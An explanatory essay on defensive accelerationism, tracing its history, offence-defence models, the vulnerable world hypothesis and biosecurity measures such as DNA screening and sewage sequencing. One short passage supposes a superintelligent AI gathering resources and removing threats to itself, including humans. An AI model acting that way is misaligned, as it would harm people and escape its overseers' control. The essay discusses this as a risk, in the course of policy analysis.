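# Defensive accelerationism: speeding up protective technology, and whose power it would protect

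## What defensive accelerationism proposes and where it came from

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a strategy of speeding up technologies that protect people from attack, disease and deception. Its supporters prefer technologies that people can run themselves, without relying on one government or company. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, named the strategy in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). Earlier versions of the idea go back at least to the 1980s, and the best-known of them left protection to a strong central power.

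Clean indoor air is a good example. A ventilation system with decent filters removes viruses from a room's air, so it protects everyone in the building, including visitors who don't know it is there. Nobody has to ask permission, track visitors or punish people who refuse to wear masks, and an air filter is of little use as a weapon. In a follow-up post, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid but instead disappears within two months. Filtered air has already cut transmission so much that it is enough for 60% of people to put on a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay home when they test positive.

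Here is how that could work, using invented numbers. If each case would normally infect three others, filtering that halves transmission lowers that to 1.5. If 60% of people then don't pass on the infection, it falls to 0.6, and the outbreak dies out because each case causes fewer than one new case on average. The story is fictional, but it illustrates the kind of safety d/acc's supporters have in mind, which comes mostly from equipment and very little from orders.

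### From active shields to differential development

In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, identifies the Mohists of ancient China as an early forerunner of the idea. By his account, they tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. They also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. Defending a city does not settle who should rule it, and the peaceful order the Mohists wanted was authoritarian.

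The modern history starts with nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He expected dangerous self-copying machines to become possible before any defence against them, because they would be far simpler to design, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. He proposed the active shield, an automated defence that would fight dangerous replicators somewhat as white blood cells fight germs. He later widened the term to cover any automated or semi-automated system "designed to protect without threatening".

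Most military defences fail that test, because a system that can destroy incoming missiles can usually destroy an opponent's defences too. Drexler described space-based interceptors with restraint built into their design. They would fire only at massed flights of missiles, whichever side had launched them, and would take no day-to-day orders from any general. Other countries could inspect the designs. Such a system would give each side some protection against the other, as a sea or a mountain range between them would.

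Drexler assumed that a "leading force", probably a government or group of governments, would develop assemblers before everyone else and build the shields. He had little faith in a balance of power, because with technology moving this fast "a lag of a single day could be fatal". The leading force would have an overwhelming military advantage for a while, and would probably use it to stop opponents from catching up. Defence would then be much easier, because the shields would face only attacks prepared in secret, with whatever resources the attacker could hide. So in the book that gave the modern idea its start, defence works partly because one side already has military dominance. Drexler saw that this meant a greater concentration of power than any in history, and he hoped that open institutions with strong checks and balances could manage it.

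In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the same worry and generalised the remedy. He argued that bans are weak because someone will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, and a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons could be terminal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, and called this policy differential technological development. In biology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors as early as possible, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. As the researcher Michael Nielsen points out in notes from 2024, the term comes from the 2002 paper, though later writers sometimes credit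 the idea to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom showed no particular wish to spread power. He considered a technology that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral, but good if "countries we identify as responsible" develop it, because it extends their lead. He recommended work on surveillance, which makes rules easier to enforce. In the extreme case, he accepted a pre-emptive strike on a country that refused to regulate a world-ending technology.

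Sandberg reviews a long list of attempted bans, from Canada's prohibition of margarine (1886 to 1949) to the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons. Bans can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, as the US government found when it tried to contain strong encryption in the 1990s. None of the bans was completely effective. The order in which technologies arrive, however, often looks accidental. Sandberg argues that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and that having vaccines first would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. This supports Bostrom's premise about bans for the most dangerous cheap technologies, but leaves delay as a real option for the rest.

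Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, restated the idea for research funders and regulators. People had discussed it widely by then, but "within a limited community", as Sandbrink and colleagues put it when they released the preprint. Their model is climate policy, where low-emission technologies reduce the harm from older ones. They distinguish three ways in which one technology can lower the risk from another:

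- A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does to a coal plant.
- A substitute does the same job with less risk, as a solar farm might.
- A defensive technology limits the damage from outside, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.

This approach requires someone who can foresee what a technology will do and can also speed up or delay its arrival. The paper describes both as "sometimes viable", a modest claim that is probably right. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), gives the approach a new name but makes much the same argument.

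The preference for spreading power came separately, from people who worried about the protector as much as the threat. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann at the Foresight Institute, a California organisation, collected decentralised approaches to reducing existential risks. The Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* then redesigned Drexler's shield to work without a leading force. It describes two dangers. In one, cheap technology lets a handful of people kill everyone. In the other, frightened people set up a world government to prevent this, and the government becomes a single point of failure that anyone could control by seizing power or blackmailing officials. To avoid both, it proposes a shield made of many separate parts that monitor one another as well as the public, so that if one part goes rogue the others can overpower it. The Institute acknowledges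 that even a divided shield would require surveillance on an unprecedented scale.

### Between the accelerationists and the pause

By the autumn of 2023, the public argument about AI had two vocal camps. One was effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose followers stress the huge benefits of technological progress and want them sooner, with progress guided mostly by markets. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a similar manifesto that October, and Fortune (2023) presented Buterin's 10,000-word essay as a response to it.

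The other camp wanted AI developers to pause or stop because it feared superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Gathering resources and removing threats to itself would help such a system achieve almost any goal, and humans both use those resources and pose a threat. Nobody knows how to give a machine a goal of protecting people that would work reliably in unexpected situations.

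Buterin accepted much of what both sides argued. He agreed with the accelerationists that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does serious harm. Life expectancy rose far more over the last century than it fell during even the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He therefore thought that anyone who wants to slow technology down needs a strong reason.

Buterin then disagrees with e/acc about direction, arguing that the pursuit of profit will not automatically lead to the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because governments and companies funded decades of research. In his view, one version of our technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it, provided that people make the effort. But in each of his cases people had years to notice the damage before they had to repair it,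 and they would not have that time with a technology that could kill most of humanity in a few weeks. Nielsen liked the essay because it manages tensions and avoids a "totalizing vision", but he raised a different difficulty. If profit is a poor guide, someone has to say what should change in the market, and Buterin left that largely open.

AI is the big exception to the essay's optimism, partly because it could cause extinction and partly because it could entrench rulers. Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb about the sky being high and the emperor far away. Even despots have had to rely on officials and soldiers who could refuse or ignore orders, and opponents could usually regroup somewhere remote. AI could remove both limits. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar tools would let a political elite of 500 control a whole country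 through automated surveillance and robot armies.

Many plans for preventing an AI catastrophe would add to this danger, since they give a small group extreme power and hope the group will use it well. Buterin ran nine social media polls asking his followers whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single body with a ten-year lead. The polls varied the platform and the monopolist. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. He admits that the polls were small. People who answer polls from a cryptocurrency founder are also more likely than most to distrust central power, so the results are evidence of that community's mood but not much evidence of the public's.

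Buterin sees defence as a way to avoid choosing between catastrophe and a strong ruler. It means fewer people get hurt, but he gives at least as much weight to a political benefit, which is that groups have less need to punish. Groups without a central authority are fairly good at rewarding what their members like and bad at penalising what they dislike. Buterin saw this with Gitcoin Grants, a scheme for funding public projects in the Ethereum community. After a row over large payouts to Twitter influencers, he proposed that people could also pay to reduce a project's funding, and many of them hated the idea. If technology makes an attack harmless, the group can often avoid deciding whom to punish. Fast vaccines leave less reason to go after "superspreaders", and secure software reduces the case for invading everyone's privacy to catch hackers. He adds that easily defended places, such as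 mountainous Switzerland, have often had freer governments.

Buterin divides defence into physical (the world of atoms) and digital (the world of bits). He then divides physical defence by scale, and digital defence by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

| Type of defence | What it deals with | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War, disaster and broken supply lines | Satellite internet, local self-sufficiency, missile interceptors |
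| Biological | Pathogens, and later nanotechnology | Clean air, rapid tests, vaccines |
| Cyber | Attacks where the culprit is clear | Hardened operating systems, security chips in phones |
| Information | Deception, where people may dispute who is at fault | Crowd-sourced fact-checks, prediction markets, scam warnings |

In the top row, Buterin rates resilient infrastructure above missile interceptors, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from the collapse of supply chains. The division between the bottom two rows is as much political as technical. Software can block a theft automatically, but a warning about misinformation depends on somebody's judgement of what is true, so this kind of defence has to draw on a large group of people. Buterin also concedes that he is "shoehorning" a little, since some of the tools he likes help well-meaning people reach a consensus but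 don't defend anyone in particular. One example is pol.is, which finds points of agreement among people who otherwise disagree.

The four types of defence do not solve the problem of superintelligence. For that, Buterin prefers to build AI as tools that extend human thinking, and eventually to connect people and machines through brain-computer interfaces. In the 2025 follow-up, he granted that this part had felt disconnected from the rest. He also said the most compelling criticism was that strong AI may arrive within a few years, long before the defences are ready.

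### What the "d" stands for

The "d" in d/acc has at least four meanings: defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin sees an "inherent tie" between defence and the spreading of power. He argues that decentralised and democratic societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a period of war and then rule by the strongest. He also warns against dropping defence, decentralisation or acceleration. In his view, people who want decentralised progress but neglect defence end up with a version of e/acc, in a world where someone can still claim to be everyone's protector and stay in power. Those who want defence and accept central control overlook that the danger often comes from central authorities. His example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Those who want decentralised defence without acceleration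 give up the benefits of growth and will lose ground to anyone who cheats.

These are good reasons to want all the parts together, but the claimed link between them is about whole societies and does not hold for every technology. A national missile shield is defensive, but it is also about as centralised as a technology can be. Only a state can pay for the radars and interceptors, and everyone under the shield depends on one chain of command to decide what to shoot at. If voters approved the spending, the shield would also be democratic, but it would still be centralised. It may not stay defensive either, since a government with a good shield can attack its neighbours with less fear of retaliation.

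The other meanings can also be separated. Buterin reports that some people who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE", keeping decentralisation but dropping defence. Carbonvote, a tool the Ethereum community used to gauge opinion on contentious decisions, needed no central leadership, but it weighted votes by currency holdings, and a few wealthy holders dominated the outcome. Bostrom's plan to extend the lead of responsible countries fits only the "differential" meaning. The label has also broadened as it spread. The programme for the first d/acc day, held at an Ethereum conference in November 2024, listed neurotechnology and longevity alongside biological defence, according to the event's page for the *d/acc closing panel* with Buterin, Hanson and Dourado.

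Which meaning takes priority matters most in the long run, because defences can outlast the situation people built them for. Entrenchment occurs when a distribution of power becomes much harder to change. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which an arrangement persists indefinitely or nearly so. The surveillance state that Buterin fears, where opponents would have nowhere to flee, would be a lock-in, and d/acc is an attempt to prevent it by making conquest too difficult for anyone.

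Yet a defence that keeps out conquerors also keeps out anyone who comes to free people from a tyrant. If, for illustration, cheap defences let a thousand communities hold off any army in the world, and tyrants ruled fifty of them, neighbours who might once have stepped in no longer could. Buterin grants a version of this when he notes that a faraway emperor leaves room for local strongmen to steal and oppress. Whoever holds wealth or territory when the defences go up also has a better chance of keeping it. If protective technology did let small, independent actors survive without a dominant protector, would it also fix in place the existing distribution of power, and would its proponents count that as a feature or a risk?

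## How a defensive advantage could protect weaker actors

Scholars of international relations have spent decades asking when a weak state can hold out against a strong one, often starting from the security dilemma. No world government protects states from each other, so each state arms itself, and the arms that make it safer can make its neighbours less safe. Britain, for instance, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but every country with a coast or colonies had reason to fear it. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the dilemma becomes much milder when defence is easier than attack. If defence is strong enough and states are roughly equal in size, he thought, conquest becomes nearly impossible and the lack of a world government matters far less. Supporters of d/acc promise similar protection to towns, companies and individuals,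 though most of these are much smaller than the states that might threaten them.

### The offence-defence balance

Jervis wrote that defence has the advantage when it is easier to protect and hold territory than to advance and take it. In money terms, he asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar an opponent spends on forces that could attack. If it needs less, arms races tend to fade. Suppose 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of attack. If one side adds $100 million of forces, the other can restore its safety with $50 million, and if that alarms the first side, it needs only $25 million in reply. A defensive advantage also lets small states hold off large ones, or at least make conquest cost more than it is worth. Jervis compared fortifications in some periods to the .45-calibre pistol in the American West, the "great equalizer".

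*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance more exactly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to capture territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This section calls that ratio the defensive advantage, or k. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, k is 3. Glaser and Kaufmann were answering critics who said that nobody could agree on what the balance was or how to measure it, and they thought the critics had exaggerated the difficulty.

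An older objection is that weapons can rarely be classified as offensive or defensive. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said a weapon is one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis conceded that no simple definition exists and that in many cases nobody can decide. Even trenches, which favour the defender, can serve an aggressor. The German army used them in the First World War to keep the French territory it had already taken.

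This is a serious problem for any plan to label weapons and ban the offensive ones. It is less of a problem for the idea of a balance, since we can ask how hard it is to take a defended position without deciding whether each rifle in the fight is offensive. Nuclear weapons show that the two questions can have different answers. Buterin lists them as favouring offence, which seems obvious because nobody can reliably stop them. Jervis thought their effect was equivalent to a strong defence, because anyone who attacks a nuclear power can expect destruction in return. But that kind of safety depends on a believable threat to kill millions of people, and the aim of d/acc is protection that threatens nobody. Buterin accepts that some technologies will be both offensive and defensive. He compares "defence" to "freedom", a word people still use although they argue about what it covers.

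People also misjudge the balance between attack and defence. Before 1914, most European leaders expected a quick war that would reward whoever attacked first, but trenches and machine guns produced a deadlock. Britain and France concluded from this that defence would dominate the next war too, while Germany invested in ways to avoid a stalemate. Anyone who wants to speed up defensive technology has to make the same kind of judgement, often about inventions not yet built.

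The evidence that a defensive advantage brings peace is mixed. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested this kind of claim against counts of wars and militarised disputes over time, and their results cast doubt on it. But they tested how often fighting breaks out, whereas d/acc relies more on the claim that weak actors will survive an attack.

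### A simple model of a contest

Economists sometimes describe a conflict with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's resources into a chance of winning. Here is a simple one, in which D is the defender's resources, A is the attacker's, and k is the defensive advantage:

Defender's chance of survival = (kD)^m / ((kD)^m + A^m)

The exponent m sets how decisive an advantage is. When m is low, luck matters a lot and the weaker side often wins, but even a modest lead makes victory almost certain when m is high.

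Suppose a defender has 1 unit of resources, an attacker has 4, and m = 2. If defence has no special advantage (k = 1), the defender's strength counts as 1 squared against 4 squared, or 1 against 16, so it survives about 6% of the time. At k = 4 the two sides are even, and the defender survives 50% of the time. At k = 8 the defender counts as 64 against 16 and survives 80% of the time. The table gives some other values.

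| Defensive advantage (k) | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6% | almost 0% |
| 3 | 43% | 36% | 5% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 61% | 90% |
| 8 | 67% | 80% | 99.9% |

As m grows, the formula approaches a threshold rule, where the attacker wins if A is greater than kD and loses if A is smaller. In the m = 10 column, raising k from 3 to 5 takes the defender from nearly certain defeat to 90% safety, while raising it from 5 to 8 adds much less.

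The threshold rule also shows how large a defensive advantage d/acc would need to protect weak actors. A village facing a neighbour with four times its resources needs k to be above 4. If it faces a state with a thousand times its resources, it needs k to be above 1,000, and few physical defences come close to that. Encryption can, because a phone encrypts a message in a fraction of a second, while no government could try every possible key to a good cipher. So whether a world favours defence depends on how unequal its members are as well as on its technology, and a k high enough to protect Belgium from France might not protect a village from a state.

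A defender can deter an attack without being sure of winning, because the attacker has to find the attack worthwhile. If an attack uses up 4 units of resources and succeeds 94% of the time, the attacker gains on average when the prize is worth a little over 4 units. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, the prize has to be worth more than 20. This gives a lot of protection against a greedy neighbour, but much less against someone who wants to do damage and doesn't care how many resources it takes.

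A defender with an 80% chance of surviving one attack has only about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of surviving ten independent attacks. To have an 80% chance of surviving all ten, the defender needs about a 98% chance of surviving each one. That requires a k of roughly 27 instead of 8 when m = 2, but only about 6 when m = 10. Weak actors therefore have more to gain from defences that work almost every time than from defences that only improve their odds.

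Real attacks are rarely independent. If every battle depends on the same unknown weakness in the wall, a defender that survives the first attack will probably survive the rest, so its chance of surviving them all stays closer to 80%. But attackers learn from failure, and a defender that loses once may not be able to try again.

### When both sides invest more

In the formula above, doubling both sides' resources changes nothing, because only their ratio matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argued that many real contests don't work like this. A wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go around half a wall. France's Maginot Line did not cover the border with Belgium, apparently in large part because of the cost, and Germany's successful invasion plan exploited that gap.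 If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have done noticeably better.

Suppose, in their model of a ground invasion, that a border has ten places where an attacker could strike, each with room for at most 1 unit of troops. The attacker breaks through at a place only if it has more than twice as many troops there as the defender, and the force that gets through equals the number of attackers minus twice the number of defenders. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker packs its troops into as few places as possible.

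With 1 unit of troops on each side, the attacker sends everything to one place, meets 0.1 units of defenders, and gets 0.8 units through. With 2 units each, the attacker fills two places and gets 1.2 units through, so larger armies help the attacker at first. With 4 units each, the amount that gets through falls back to 0.8 units, and with 5 units each it falls to zero, because every place then has half a unit of defenders, which is just enough to stop a full unit of attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

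They found the same pattern in the search for software flaws. An attacker can exploit only the flaws that the defender has missed. If a program has N flaws and the two sides find A and D of them at random, the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. With ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable ones if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 again if each finds nine, and zero if each finds all ten. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, which favors the defender.

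The turn towards defence comes when a defender can cover every route of attack, and when full coverage of a route is enough to win there. Missile defence probably does not meet these conditions. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target and the defender fires one at each incoming missile, then on average 1 missile in an attack of 10 gets through, and 100 in an attack of 1,000. To stop them all, the defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect bigger missile stockpiles on both sides to keep favouring the attacker.

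For d/acc, this means that some defensive spending might not make people safer until there is a great deal of it, particularly if attackers are spending more too. Small communities can't afford to cover every route on their own, but in Garfinkel and Dafoe's software case, the defender is everyone with an interest in fixing the flaws, taken together. When one company repairs a widely used program, a village that installs the update gets the same protection as a government. Small actors may do best with defences that somebody pays for once and everybody can copy.

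A technology that reduces attack's advantage from very large to moderate could also leave states worse off, even though it moves the balance in the direction d/acc supporters want. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a large advantage, since a few weapons are enough to deter attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to deter each other and the wars that still happen are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter, smaller and less damaging. The model covers two states and doesn't carry over easily to viruses or hackers.

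### The vulnerable world hypothesis

All these models take the number of attackers as given. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would happen if a technology let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that people could make nuclear weapons at home from common materials. It was luck that these weapons turned out to be hard to build.

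The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crime within their borders, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that at least a few would use a weapon of mass destruction even if doing so killed them. Bostrom did not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but if it is, he saw two main ways to stabilise the world. One is policing that could stop any individual before they act, which he illustrated with a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear. The other is global governance strong enough to restrain every state. He recognised that both could help a tyrant but thought they might be necessary anyway.

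According to d/acc, better protection reduces the need for both. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people a year try to start a catastrophe and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. If police stop 99% of the attempts, ten remain, and the chance of a safe year rises to about 90%. Defences that make each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed have the same effect without any policing. So does a mixture in which police stop 90% of attempts and defences make the rest ten times less likely to succeed. Policing that stops 90% of attempts is much less frightening than policing that stops 99%, and it probably takes much less surveillance. But a 90% chance of surviving each year is only about a 35% chance of surviving a decade, so policing and defences would both have to keep improving.

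A defensive advantage could also remove some of the need for global governance. Jervis's argument implies that well-defended states don't need a world government to stop them from conquering each other. But he added that without one, it would still be hard to provide collective goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay for them. Bostrom's urn includes dangers that raise this problem, such as a much worse version of global warming, where the harm comes from millions of people doing ordinary things. Defenses against attack wouldn't prevent that harm, though cheap clean energy would help.

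D/acc's answer to Bostrom succeeds only if every dangerous invention has an affordable defence, because even one without a defence would leave us unprotected. If they all have one, surveillance on the scale Bostrom describes would do terrible harm to achieve something that vaccines and filters could do. Buterin admits that defence can't solve everything. He says we don't want a world where everyone has to wear body armour, and he recommends defensive technology only in areas where it can work. Bostrom's worry is about the areas where it can't. D/acc is therefore more convincing as a way to need less surveillance than as a reason to think we will never need any.

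### From security to freedom

Buterin's main evidence that easy defence leads to freer government is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power, voters settle major questions by referendum, and many people don't know who the president is. He attributes the country's survival to good political strategy and to its mountains. He also points to Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, whose stateless peoples James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009). Buterin says they too kept their independence largely because of the terrain. He contrasts both places with the open Eurasian steppes, which he calls "the exact opposite of a governance utopia".

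There are good reasons to expect a defensive advantage to give weaker actors some protection. Jervis argued that the easier it is to destroy a state, the more reason it has to join a larger one or keep a large army. States that are hard to conquer can stay small and spend less on their armies. Security can also make governments more tolerant. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and was relaxed about revolutions on the Continent. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides, and its foreign minister, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states. A government that fears invasion also has an excuse for emergency powers at home.

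But the examples don't show that defence produces freedom. French armies overran Switzerland in 1798 despite its mountains. Denmark and the Netherlands are free even though they are flat. Afghanistan is difficult to invade, and Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour on how usefully its lack of roads held back Russia, yet it is not a liberal utopia. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, for reasons unrelated to the country's terrain. Terrain may help explain how a free country survived among stronger neighbours, but not why it was free to begin with.

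Zomia differs slightly because its people relied on escape as much as on defence. In Scott's account, many of them had fled the valley kingdoms, and they moved often and grew crops that officials found hard to count or seize. He thought this way of life had largely ended by the middle of the twentieth century, once states had roads, aircraft and telephones. Technology had removed the hills' protection, and supporters of d/acc hope that other technologies can restore some of it, ideally without the isolation. Buterin notes that Switzerland and island states combine protection with openness to trade, since they are easy for traders to enter but not for armies.

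Medieval Europe is the hardest case for Buterin's argument. Jervis cites the historian John Nef, who found that fortresses improved faster than the means of destroying them from the twelfth century to the late thirteenth. This benefited lords with castles, but probably did less for the peasants who lived under them. Jervis also observed that states tend to crush their feudal barons in periods when conquest is easy. In his 2025 follow-up, Buterin wrote that he wants defence like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". He is right to draw the distinction, but it does not depend on the size of the defensive advantage.

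In the contest model, suppose a castle's owner has 1 unit of resources and the castle gives him a k of 20. With m = 2, he has an 80% chance of holding out against a king who sends 10 units, and the same chance against his own peasants if they revolt with 10 units. A higher k would make him safer from both.

Buterin's argument for freedom needs defence to be decentralised, which a large k doesn't guarantee. The old Swiss cantons relied heavily on militias of ordinary men, so the defenders had some say in what they defended, whereas a castle has one owner, who decides when to shut the gate. Air filters are more decentralised than castles, because whoever installs one in a classroom gains no power to shut anyone out.

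## Protecting people from pandemics and engineered disease

Supporters of d/acc cite biology more than any other field, partly because many protections work against diseases that nobody has identified yet. A good respirator, for example, works from the first day of an outbreak. Most of these tools, like air filters, are also of little use to an attacker, but a vaccine could help protect attackers from their own weapon, and the machines that make DNA for vaccine research can also be used to cause harm.

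### Delay, detect and defend

The layered approach to these protections comes from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who discovered a way to spread engineered genes through whole wild species. Esvelt (2022) argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that society should delay access to dangerous pathogens for as long as possible and use the time to build systems that detect outbreaks early and stop almost all infections.

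Esvelt estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to make a virus from published instructions. They didn't know of one that would clearly cause a new pandemic, but he worried that well-meaning researchers would find one and publish it. Powerful states have little use for such a weapon because they can't aim it, but Esvelt, like Bostrom, worried about the few people, such as members of doomsday cults, who would use one whatever the punishment. He proposed a treaty against the experiments that identify pandemic-capable viruses, and insurance rules that would make laboratories pay for the risks they create. The other protections differ a lot in who can run them.

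| Protection | Layer | Does it work on an unknown pathogen? | Who can run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Delay | Less well | Suppliers, under rules a state enforces |
| Untargeted sequencing of sewage | Detect | Yes, once it is spreading | A city, airport or research group |
| Reusable respirators | Defend | Yes, if it is airborne | One person |
| Ventilation, filters and germicidal light | Defend | Yes, if it is airborne | Whoever controls a room |
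| Vaccines | Defend | No | Large manufacturers, with a state's approval |

Esvelt was counting trained scientists, and AI might increase that number by teaching people who have never worked in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt safe laboratory tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

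That is reassuring, but with only nine finishers the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

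AI helped novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. So in mid-2025 practical laboratory skill was still a barrier, even though AI could already help with much of the knowledge. AI models have improved a great deal since then, and the trial didn't measure how much the newer ones would help.

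### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Screening means the company checks each order for dangerous sequences and verifies the customer's identity. Esvelt estimated that secure and universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. Screening has to be nearly universal because a customer one company turns away can try another.

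In the United States, screening was voluntary until 5 November 2026, when the government issued a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a report in *Science*. Esvelt welcomed the policy but noted that it covers only researchers with federal money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that it applies only inside the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has to implement much of the policy without a budget large enough for the work.

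Congress could extend the screening rules beyond federal grantees, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) describes a January 2026 bill that would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, presents this requirement as a "stopgap" while the government works out a fuller system.

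American rules might also spread abroad without a treaty. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep selling to the American market, and notes that the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts. She also warns of regulatory capture, where an industry gains too much influence over its own rules.

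Sentinel Bio, a funder of work on biological security, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Up to a fifth of suppliers could still not do so, so *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) also calls for policies that stop a bad actor from easily finding out which suppliers might let an order through. It calls for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and for legitimate customers to keep cheap and easy access.

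Screening is defensive but hard to call decentralised. A town gains almost nothing by screening its own DNA orders if the next town doesn't. Somebody has to decide which sequences are dangerous and which customers are legitimate, and keep some of the details secret. Researchers and a foundation that Esvelt co-founded are developing cryptographic methods to make screening more secure. These could limit how much customers have to reveal, but someone would still have to choose what to block. That power is much narrower than the mass surveillance in Bostrom's vulnerable world, because it covers only purchases of one product, but accepting screening still means accepting a central gatekeeper for at least one technology.

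### Finding an outbreak early

A standard laboratory test checks for one known pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a virus that nobody thought to look for. Sewage is a convenient source because one sample can cover a whole city and nobody has to visit a doctor.

Nearly all the fragments come from harmless bacteria and other ordinary sources, which makes a new pathogen hard to spot. But a new pandemic should spread roughly exponentially at first, so analysts can search for sequences that take up a rapidly rising share of the samples, even if they don't know what the sequences do. Esvelt claims that untargeted sequencing can reliably detect every exponentially spreading biological threat. That is plausible in principle if the pathogen leaves genetic material in whatever people are sampling.

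How early the warning comes depends on how much sequencing someone pays for. Suppose, for illustration, that infections double every three days and that a laboratory can detect the virus once 1% of a city has it. If the laboratory reads ten times as many fragments, it might detect the virus at 0.1%, about ten days earlier. Reading a hundred times as many might gain twenty days. Each extra ten days would cost roughly ten times as much as the last, unless sequencing became cheaper.

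The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a national sewage-monitoring programme since 2020, but it mostly tests for known pathogens. So far, mainly research groups and pilot projects have used untargeted sequencing. A city or an airport can use it without a national government's permission, though much of the benefit goes to other places that get the warning in time.

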